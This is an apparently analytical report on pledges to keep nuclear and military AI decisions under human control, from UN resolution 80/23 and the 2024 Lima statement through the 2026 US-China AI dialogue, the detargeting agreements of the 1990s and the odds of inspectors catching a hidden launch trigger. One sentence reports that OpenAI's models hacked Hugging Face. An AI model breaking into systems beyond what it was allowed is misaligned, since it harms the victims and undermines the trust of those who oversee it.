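RSIS argues that resolution 80/23 has begun to create a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave that can influence even governments with no legal duty to follow it. In its view, later talks can now start from the phrase "human control and oversight", and governments have a place to develop it. RSIS also treats the opposition as evidence of this, suggesting that four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty voted against the text to guard against such expectations.

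That inference is weak for the United States and Russia. Both also opposed the wider resolution on military AI and another on autonomous weapons, so they might have rejected a nuclear text even if they expected it to have little influence. The inference is more plausible for Britain and France, which opposed neither resolution. Their concern about customary law suggests that they take the possible effects of non-binding texts seriously.

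Sceptics can object that the resolution is not binding and that its 118 supporters have no nuclear command systems to keep under human control. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the resolution a cautious step towards lower risk, but says that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states still limit it.

Governments' later actions are a better test than the number of votes. The Assembly had urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies, and some new statements followed. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Russia gave its assurance within about seven months of warning that any such declaration would be speculative.

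Russia's statement is the best evidence that the pressure had some effect, but it is far from proof. Russia might have written the same sentence without the vote, since the review conference gave it an occasion to report on its nuclear policy anyway. The reports from the United States, Russia and France also did not describe the "implementation mechanisms" that the Assembly had asked about. A government can repeat a principle at little risk, but describing how its command system applies it could reveal secrets.

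A large majority of states kept the talks on autonomous weapons going but could not determine their outcome without the leading military powers. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6 for work towards an international instrument, with the United States and Russia against. In November 2026 governments agreed to continue the talks but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

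Norms also have more force when other governments can see a violation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but 178 states have ratified it, and its monitoring system, as Australia reminded the First Committee, can detect nuclear explosions wherever they occur. A government that tests a bomb must expect others to find out and protest. No similar sensor would detect a government connecting software to its launch system, so the government could secretly break the norm and continue to affirm it.

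## From Lima to Shenzhen: what the leaders have agreed

Washington and Beijing have got further in meetings between their presidents than at the United Nations. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a short statement on nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen that November, when Vladimir Putin joined them for a summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Most of what came out of these meetings is recorded only in each government's own account, and those accounts don't always match.

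### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the White House's account that they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Beijing made the same point in its own summary. The presidents signed no joint document, so the commitment rests on these two official summaries.

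American and Chinese officials had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva six months earlier but did not produce a joint statement. The Lima sentence was easier to agree on because neither government had to change any practice it had acknowledged.

The sentence does not mention AI, so it also covers fixed automatic triggers. But it applies only to launch decisions, and the presidents did not define "control".

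### China's reasons

China accepted the Lima sentence two months after staying out of the Seoul blueprint, and a year later it abstained on resolution 80/23. Its official position on nuclear weapons helps explain why it would accept a narrow promise and avoid broader ones.

China says it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. A government that keeps to that policy has no use for a machine that starts a nuclear war, so it gives up very little by promising to leave the decision to humans. A promise about warning systems could restrict it more. If the Pentagon is right that China is preparing to launch before incoming warheads land, Chinese leaders will need fast software to help them judge whether an attack is real, and Xi promised nothing about that software in Lima.

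Beijing's main argument against arms control talks is that it has far fewer weapons than the United States and Russia. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected a three-way treaty on reductions for this reason. By SIPRI's figures, China's 620 warheads amount to about an eighth of the American total and a ninth of the Russian one. The gap is a reasonable objection to equal cuts, but not to a promise about who makes the launch decision, which restricts a state about equally whether it owns 600 warheads or 6,000.

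China may prefer a pledge without verification, because a small nuclear force depends more on secrecy to survive a first strike than a large one does. Inspectors in Chinese command posts might learn things that would be less dangerous for a country with thousands of warheads to reveal.

Chinese officials have also worried about military AI for some time. Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China warned that it could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and upset the global strategic balance. Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. The Party also has its own reasons not to let a machine give military orders, because it insists on commanding the armed forces itself.

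China's white paper on arms control, published a year after Lima, is looser than the Lima sentence because it refers to human responsibility rather than human control. The difference could come from the English translation. But if it reflects Chinese policy, Xi accepted firmer wording with Biden than his government uses on its own.

### Washington, September 2026

The Trump administration took up the subject through trade talks. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal did not cover American controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept.

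Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had already discussed AI in Geneva two years before, so this was the first dialogue only under that mechanism. The setting matters for nuclear weapons because officials who negotiate tariffs do not run nuclear command systems and may know little about them.

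Xi was in Washington on a state visit from 23 to 25 September, and the two presidents described different aims for AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Trump wrote on the morning of 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Two days earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Hours after Trump's post, Xi stood next to him at the White House and said the two countries should ensure that AI development "is always under human control".

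Roytburg thinks Xi's language lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party while Trump claims that China shares his hands-off approach. Xi also had an audience outside the United States. In July, China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

The visit still produced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match in substance. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. But the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026".

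Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text did not use it. Although the name itself matters little, the mismatch shows that one government's account of a meeting is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

Beijing added in its account of the presidents' conversation that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan notes that this echoes the Lima statement. The new sentence applies to every kind of AI, from chatbots to missiles, but it doesn't specify any decision that a human must make, so it adds little to the Lima statement about nuclear weapons.

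China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This separate result of the visit may matter more in a crisis, but the ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

### What counts as an incident

Comparing the AI incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone," as some people have, assumes that someone has decided when to use it. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

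The most likely subject is trouble with commercial AI models. OpenAI's models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, that summer. The day before Trump and Xi met at the White House, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for fast, shared reporting of incidents. If a Chinese or American model broke into computers in the other country, a quick explanation could stop the victim from treating it as a deliberate attack.

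Faults in nuclear command systems would be harder to report. Suppose American warning software mistook a Chinese satellite launch for a missile attack, and officers caught the mistake after ten minutes. China would want to know, because American forces might have raised their readiness in the meantime. But reporting the fault would also show a rival where the warning system was weak. Neither government has published anything indicating whether such a case would count as an AI incident.

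Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and don't restrain either country's AI. They could still be useful, since a working channel, unlike the Lima statement, would give officials practice in talking about AI failures.

### The exchange due in November

After Xi went home, Beijing expressed support for the dialogue but gave few details. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue it and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. When a Bloomberg journalist asked on 8 October when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to the Chinese news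 site Wallstreetcn.

The fullest Chinese preview came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), it cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specific problems in November. The account saw three possible subjects:

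- shared categories of AI risk, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control
- rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report
- a wider framework in which other countries would also have a voice

The article does not mention nuclear weapons. The second item shows that at least some people close to the Chinese side wanted firmer rules for the channel than either government had announced.

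Bessent gave the American preview in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

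It is unclear whether the exchange took place. It was still due on 17 November, and by early December neither government seems to have announced that officials had met for it. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Washington may count that conversation as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met separately without announcing it.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump had put "denuclearization" on the agenda without making clear what he meant. The day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) advised modest expectations and listed results that would count as progress.

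Its list began with commitments by all three countries to "maintain meaningful human control over nuclear-use decisions", along with channels for senior officials to discuss the risks of AI in nuclear systems. It also called for each government to carry out regular fail-safe reviews, in which a state checks its own nuclear systems for ways someone could use them by accident, by mistake or without authority. It recommended that Washington and Beijing improve their crisis communications and begin talks on warning each other before ballistic missile tests. The United States and Russia already give each other such warnings, as do Russia and China. The last item was a commitment to American talks with both Russia and China on strategic stability.

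Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of the leaders' four-point declaration. In the first three points, they committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and objected to the International Criminal Court abusing its jurisdiction over state officials. The court has had a warrant out for Putin's arrest since 2023.

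The fourth point concerns nuclear weapons. In its first sentence, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985 and the P5 leaders repeated in January 2022. In its second, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but did not say when it would happen or who would take part.

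The declaration does not mention AI. The promised dialogue could include it, since software in a warning system is clearly a nuclear risk, but only if one of the three governments raises the subject and the others agree to discuss it. The declaration partly meets the last of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's requests and none of the others. The September plan for a memorandum on military crisis communications partly meets another, but it came from the earlier meeting and does not include Russia.

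None of the three governments has explained the omission. Trump and Xi had their own channel for discussing AI and may not have wanted to share it. Trump also opposed international rules, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the summit. Russia had told the United Nations a year earlier that a commitment on human control was premature without agreed definitions. The text may also have been too short to include a subject that needed any negotiation.

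At a news conference afterwards, Putin conceded that the declaration's aims were modest and said that no country would be made to follow it, Reuters reported. This is true of any political declaration, and this one contained very few commitments on nuclear weapons beyond holding the dialogue. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi promised that the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level.

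Asked to rate the summit out of ten, Trump gave it a twelve. Outside opinion was mixed at best. Kimball called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but said "we need much more than rhetoric". Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, found the attack on international courts the most interesting part. He thought Putin was a winner because the meeting helped him escape his "pariah status".

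Even so, the declaration is the only published nuclear text of 2026 that all three presidents agreed on together. It shows that they can agree on a sentence about nuclear war when it requires no concessions. A sentence on human control would require almost none, at least if it covered only the launch decision, so its absence is probably better explained by the leaders' priorities than by secret plans for automation.

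### What Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed

The strongest claim about AI came the next day from Bessent, who had returned from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his interview with CNBC. Under the agreement he described, a person should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Trump and Xi had also ruled out AI that was "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he restated the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

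These formulas differ in scope. The first would require a human when a drone picks out a single truck, because choosing a target is a military decision. The last might not, because destroying a truck is not a major operation. A nuclear launch is a major military action on any reading, so all three would cover it. In that respect, Bessent's account extends the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to conventional war.

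But Bessent spoke of a human being "involved", which is weaker than the presidents' word in Lima, "control". "Involved" might cover a technician who had only switched the system on that morning. Bessent's first formula even describes AI as making the decision, with a human somewhere in the process.

"Major" also needs a definition. Warships and air-defence batteries already carry systems that can shoot down incoming missiles with little or no human help, because a crew might not react in time. Firing one interceptor is a minor act, but a mistaken shot at an airliner could start a war. "Launched" is also a problem, because it covers the start of an operation but not what AI does afterwards. None of the three formulas clearly covers the use of AI for warning or advice.

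Beijing does not seem to have confirmed the agreement. Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, which is consistent with Bessent's account but much vaguer. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent's account is believable. Xi had said in September that AI must stay under human control, and China gives up little by accepting the principle. Bessent had no obvious motive to invent the agreement, though he did have one to make the trip look productive, since he presented the agreement as one of its major achievements. But there is no Chinese text. If a Chinese system started a major attack by itself, Washington could accuse Beijing of breaking its word, and Beijing could reply that it had never published such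 a promise.

Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he said that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he defended restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He could sincerely hold both positions, because a government can want its rival to have weaker AI and also want that rival to keep people in charge of it.

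### The P5 in October and the G20 in December

Between the Washington and Shenzhen summits, officials from the P5 met in New York in the week of 5 October to improve their understanding of one another's nuclear doctrines. They did not publicise the meeting, and diplomats described it to the Arms Control Association only anonymously (*Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026). The five have held such informal talks since 2010, though infrequently and never between heads of state.

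This is the forum in which Paul Dean invited Russian and Chinese statements on human control in 2024, and the only regular one in which all three governments discuss nuclear policy. In April 2026 France, which chairs the group, announced the subjects it wanted the five to discuss that year: measures to reduce strategic risks, a halt to producing material for weapons, the nuclear test ban treaty and talks on strategic stability. AI would fit under risk reduction or strategic stability, but none of the five has published what its officials discussed in October, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came up.

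Relations in New York were poor that week. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, gave a presentation that several diplomatic observers called "confrontational". He accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020 and Russia of secret tests in the past, and argued that the test ban treaty's monitoring system could not detect every violation. In advertising the event, the American mission had called the norm against testing an "illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

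Six weeks later, Bessent presented an unwritten understanding on military AI as a major achievement, although no monitoring system supports it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a treaty with a worldwide network of sensors creates only an illusion. If that view is right, a promise about software that one side has described on television deserves even less confidence.

There was another reason in the same weeks to be cautious about unconfirmed accounts. On 6 October CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories. Three days later, senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association. Either version could be true, and Beijing could likewise deny Bessent's account if it decided to comment on it.

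Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. The unfinished business AsiaOne mentions is about trade, chiefly tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce, but the meeting would also give the two governments an easy opportunity to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing. If China confirmed even one of Bessent's formulations, the understanding would be a much stronger commitment.

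### The wordings compared

| Wording | Who is bound | Actions covered | What is written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching summaries by the two governments |
| Xi in Washington, September 2026 | China | AI in general, with no weapon or decision named | China's account of the meeting |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | Talks on AI risks, and warnings of undefined "incidents" | Two official texts that differ slightly |
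| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | The United States, Russia and China | Dialogue on nuclear risks, with no mention of AI | A joint text |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | The United States and China, according to Washington | "Major military actions" by AI | No official text, only a television interview |

All these commitments are political rather than legally binding. The United States and China have published matching language on human control only for the nuclear launch decision, and Russia has not joined them. None of the five wordings sets a specific rule for AI that classifies a radar signal or drafts a president's options.

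## The detargeting agreements of the 1990s: an earlier promise about software

Between 1994 and 1998, the United States, Russia and China made three bilateral agreements not to aim long-range nuclear missiles at each other. These agreements concerned instructions stored in computers, as a pledge on human control would. No government could check whether another had kept its promise.

### Three pairs of governments

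The idea of detargeting seems to have started in Moscow. In The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, Vladimir Kozin, an arms control official at the Russian Foreign Ministry, traced it to a small office in the ministry soon after the failed coup of August 1991. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin told the UN secretary-general that it was obsolete for Russia and NATO's nuclear powers to aim at each other, and in April 1993 he raised the plan with Bill Clinton.

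The US and Russian presidents announced a detargeting agreement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. From 30 May, according to a White House statement (1994), "no country will be targeted by the strategic forces of either side". This applied to how the two countries ran their forces "day-to-day", so it did not cover a war or a crisis. Britain and Russia reached a similar agreement that February.

Russia and China followed with their own agreement on 3 September 1994, when Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin met in Moscow and also settled the last part of their land border dispute (*China, Russia Settle Final Land Border Dispute*, Los Angeles Times, 1994). The Federation of American Scientists gives the title of their joint statement, which covers "Detargeting of Strategic Nuclear Weapons Against Each Other" and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other.

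The American agreement with China took longer because Beijing wanted the same combination of detargeting and a mutual promise of no first use. Erlanger (1998), in *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles*, reported that an attempt in 1997 failed when China insisted on that promise. American doctrine had always rejected such promises as "essentially meaningless and unverifiable", although critics said much the same about detargeting. China then dropped its condition, and on 27 June 1998 Clinton and Jiang announced that their countries "will not target strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other" (White House, *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit*, 1998).

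### What changed inside a missile

A ballistic missile stands upright in its silo, and its guidance system steers it towards a target after launch. Detargeting changed the target setting in the weapon system's computers. The White House explained in 1994 that these computers stored several possible targets, and that American missiles on routine alert had until then been set to one from the war plans.

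Three of the four American missile types (Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper) would hold no target data. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to keep its guidance system aligned, so the Americans would aim it at the open ocean.

Russia told the United States that its measures were "comparable", but accounts of them differ. Kozin, writing about four months before the deadline, said that Russia would withdraw the flight programs from all its strategic missiles. The Russian defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer suggested in The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* that Russian missiles received their targets together with the launch signal, so he thought there was probably little to withdraw.

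In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997), Bruce Blair, who had earlier made Perimeter public, testified to Congress that the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. A Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or London. An American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean. If Blair was right, the agreement protected Russians but not Americans from the other side's accidental launches.

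Blair also said that the Russian General Staff could re-aim all its silo-based missiles in ten seconds with one order over a computer network called Signal-A, and that the United States could re-aim its missiles just as fast. Officials gave longer times. The White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994) put the time at minutes. General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's land-based missiles, told CBS that most of the missiles could be re-aimed in minutes. Waller (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, quotes a Russian admiral as saying that submarines could retarget their missiles within an hour without returning to base.

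These figures may not conflict. Blair was describing a computer command to missiles in silos, while the officials may have meant the whole procedure or other missiles. An hour is a short delay for a government that has decided to go to war, and ten seconds would make no practical difference even under a surprise attack.

### Why nobody could check

A missile looks the same from the outside whichever target its computer holds, so satellites could not show whether either side had complied. An inspector would have had to read the computer's memory, which might have revealed war plans. Even then, the operators could have restored the old target as soon as the inspector left.

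At the 1994 briefing, the American official said that there would be no verification measures, and that Russia had not objected to any because the issue "didn't really come up". The official compared detargeting to other parallel steps the two countries had taken without inspections, such as removing bombs from bombers.

Kozin thought verification was difficult but possible. He described a proposal to attach a tamper-proof electronic tag to each missile's computer and let the other side read it through a satellite link. He admitted this would hardly work on a submerged submarine. He didn't explain how a tag would distinguish an empty target setting from a wartime one.

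The two militaries exchanged very detailed descriptions of how they would detarget their missiles, which the American official found "astonishing" so soon after the Cold War. An expert might notice if a description made no technical sense, but could not tell whether the other side had followed it. When CBS asked Sergeyev whether either side could verify the change, he said they had no system for doing so and were acting "on total confidence to one another". *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), the House of Representatives' record of a June 1997 debate on the defence budget, includes a transcript of this exchange.

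### The dispute over its value

Blair called Clinton and Yeltsin's steps "entirely cosmetic and symbolic". Both sides still had their wartime targets preprogrammed and could launch a deliberate attack as quickly as before.

An incident on 25 January 1995, eight months after the deadline, supports this criticism. Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket, and the military treated it as a possible attack. Blair testified that the false alarm triggered an emergency conference involving Yeltsin and activated Russia's "nuclear suitcases", which leaders would use to authorise a launch. Detargeting offered no protection, because the danger was that Yeltsin would launch on purpose after a false warning. An AI pledge that covered only launch decisions would also leave open the risk of a leader acting on a false warning.

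Critics in Congress objected more to how Clinton described the agreement. In the 1997 debate, Representative Curt Weldon, a Republican, complained that the president had assured Americans 130 times that Russian missiles no longer pointed at them. Weldon said the Pentagon had reported to Congress that this was impossible to verify, and he proposed an amendment requiring the president to certify whether the United States could do so. Ronald Dellums, the Democrat who spoke against the amendment, shared the concern but thought certification would demand the impossible. He preferred a report, and wanted the law to call for efforts to make the promise verifiable.

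Clinton sometimes claimed more than anyone had promised. In a televised debate in October 1996, he said that no nuclear missiles were pointed at American children. China had not yet agreed to detarget, and Erlanger later cited a CIA estimate that about 13 Chinese missiles were aimed at the United States.

The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) summarises the two main arguments for the agreement. Defenders said that it showed better relations between former enemies, and that a missile launched by accident would not hit a strategic target. Felgenhauer doubted that detargeting had changed much in Russia, but accepted that it made an accidental nuclear war less likely.

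Clinton again overstated the effect of detargeting in 1998, when he said it "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch between the United States and China (Diamond, *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*). Changing a missile's target cannot stop it from launching, and even a missile headed for the open ocean could set off the other side's warning system.

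The safety argument is sound for American missiles, if the military did what the White House described. For Russian missiles, it depends on whether Blair was right about the switch back to wartime targets. The political benefit is harder to assess, because the agreements were as much a result of good relations as a cause of them. The talks were probably more valuable than the promise, because they got Russian generals and Pentagon officials to discuss their missiles in detail.

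Some critics wanted physical changes instead. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) urged governments to stop keeping missiles constantly ready to fire. Storing warheads away from their missiles, for example, would slow an attack far more than changing a computer setting. In May 1997 Yeltsin seemed to offer something like this when he announced in Paris that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly said he had meant only that Russia would stop aiming missiles at those countries.

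### What became of the promises

None of the three governments appears to have formally disowned its promise. Russia and China repeated theirs in a 1996 declaration and made it legally binding in their friendship treaty of July 2001, in which they reaffirm their commitment "not to target strategic nuclear missiles on each other". The treaty, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 14 August 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001), runs for 20 years and then renews automatically for five years at a time unless one side gives notice. It provides no way to check whether either side is keeping the promise.

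The American and Russian promise remained political. In 2009 a senior Russian legislator said his country "strictly adheres" to it and suggested that a proposal by American researchers to aim at Russian industrial sites would violate international law. FAS, which had helped write the proposal, replied in *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* that the two governments had agreed to "detargeting", not "nontargeting". They had cleared or changed the target settings in their missiles, but still prepared detailed plans to strike each other and kept close to 2,000 warheads on alert.

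In January 2022 the leaders of the P5 countries said they did not aim nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state, as reported in ThePrint's *Five nuclear-weapon states issue first joint statement on preventing N-war, arms race*. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven weeks later. The promise has probably lasted so long because it constrains governments so little. A government that can re-aim its missiles within minutes gains almost nothing by renouncing the promise.

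### How far the comparison with AI goes

A missile's target and a launch system's pause for human approval can both be set in software. An operator might change either one quickly, and a satellite would not detect the change.

But detargeting limited only the target stored in a missile's computer on an ordinary day. Presidents and generals kept all their authority over the weapons, and the American statement's "day-to-day" wording left them free to restore the targets in a crisis. A pledge on human control would limit who or what decides to launch. It would have to hold during a crisis, when a government afraid of losing its leaders would have the most reason to abandon it. If the pledge lapsed whenever war seemed imminent, leaders would be free to switch on the automatic mode that Perimeter reportedly has.

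An AI pledge could also be harder to break quickly than a detargeting agreement. Missiles are designed to accept new targets, so retargeting them requires no new equipment. A state without an automatic launch system would first have to connect its sensors to its launch network, then write and test the software. That would probably take years and involve many people, any of whom might reveal the work.

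A state that already has most of the equipment would not face this delay. Blair testified that the Russian General Staff could launch land-based missiles by remote control from war rooms near Moscow, bypassing the crews at the silos. Russia could therefore automate such a launch by replacing only the officers in the war room. If Perimeter already has an automatic mode, switching it on might take no longer than retargeting a missile.

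Outsiders would also find it harder to tell afterwards whether a state had broken an AI pledge. If a detargeted missile launched by accident, where it landed would be strong evidence of whether its owner had changed the setting, but a missile's flight path does not show whether a person approved the launch.

The most useful part of detargeting was that American missiles would, by default, fall into the sea if launched by mistake. Keeping a human in the loop also sets a safe default. A government has good reason to want a safe default even if it distrusts its rivals, because an accidental strike would invite retaliation. But its rivals would still need to know which default it had chosen. Russia described its detargeting measures as comparable to the American ones, yet by Blair's account the two countries' missiles had opposite defaults. Two governments could similarly promise "human control"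 while one keeps a human in the loop and the other only on the loop.

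## Inspecting a launch system: a worked verification problem

A government would have to inspect a rival's launch system to learn which default the rival had chosen. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases for decades, but they were there to count weapons, and a count does not show who or what would give the order to fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists dangers of AI, including that countries may have no way to verify human control of nuclear weapons.

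### What inspectors could count

New START allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at sites with deployed weapons, and up to eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the State Department fact sheet *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). On a Type One visit, inspectors could pick one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles, but had to cover each one separately, as NTI's *New START Treaty* explains. The inspectors therefore learned the number of warheads without seeing their design.

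They could also check what they saw against a shared database. Every missile under the treaty had a serial number, and each side notified the other when a missile left the factory or moved to another site. An inspector who found a missile with the wrong number had evidence of a violation.

The treaty even covered changes that a state might reverse. The United States had converted four ballistic missile submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place. It agreed to show Russia that the launch tubes could no longer fire ballistic missiles. Russian inspectors could return up to six times over the life of the treaty to check that nobody had changed the tubes back.

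The 1991 START I treaty allowed 28 inspections a year. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, each Type One inspection under New START gathered information that would have required two inspections under START I. New START inspectors also had fewer sites to cover. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 35 in Russia, compared with 70 in four former Soviet republics under START I.

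Satellites could not replace this access. After the access ended, Russia said it was still observing the treaty's limits. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the US State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2024, because Russia had been close to that limit when it last supplied data.

### The chance of catching a cheat

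Inspectors cannot look at everything, so they rely on samples. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 400 launchers and has illegally altered 40 of them. Inspectors choose 18 at random in a year and recognise any altered launcher they see. The chance that the first one they pick is legal is 360 in 400. If it is, 359 of the remaining 399 are legal, and so on. Multiplying the 18 fractions gives the chance that the inspectors miss every altered launcher:

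360/400 × 359/399 × … × 343/383 ≈ 0.144

Their chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − 0.144, or about 86 per cent. In general, if K of N launchers break the rules and inspectors visit n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the state keeps cheating and the inspectors draw a fresh sample the next year, their chance over the two years rises to about 98 per cent.

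This example overstates the chance of detection under New START. Only ten of the 18 visits could include a warhead count, each on a single missile, which lowers the chance to about 66 per cent. Smaller-scale cheating is also harder to detect. If the state had altered only four launchers, 18 visits would find one about 17 per cent of the time.

However, four launchers out of 400 would hardly change the military balance. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary. Nitze asked only that a state be able to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond. An automatic launch trigger makes this standard much harder to meet, because a single one could start a nuclear war and a rival might learn of it only when the missiles were in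 the air.

The 86 per cent chance depends on inspectors recognising an altered launcher when they see it. If the illegal alteration is a program, operators could delete it before the inspectors arrive. If the operators failed to do so on only one altered launcher in a hundred, 18 visits would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding the program, and visits to all 400 launchers would have only about a one-in-three chance. If the operators never failed, the chance would be zero however many launchers the inspectors visited.

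A state could put the program, an automatic trigger, in one central computer that sends orders to every missile instead of in the launchers. All 400 launchers would then be legal, K would be zero, and inspectors who examined every launcher would find nothing wrong. If Blair's testimony is right, Russia may already have much of the equipment for such a system.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

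Someone can copy, change or delete a program without leaving a physical trace. Nuclear inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Inspectors at an AI data centre would have nothing similar to measure, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). A weapon that selects its own targets may look identical to a remotely controlled one, and an article in Lawfare notes that the difference is sometimes "just a setting".

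Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons, so they had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty. But they expected that a state would struggle to hide the large-scale testing such weapons need. Tests of a launch system could be easier to hide. American intelligence noticed the 1984 rehearsal of Perimeter because real rockets flew, but engineers could test an automatic mode indoors with simulated rockets.

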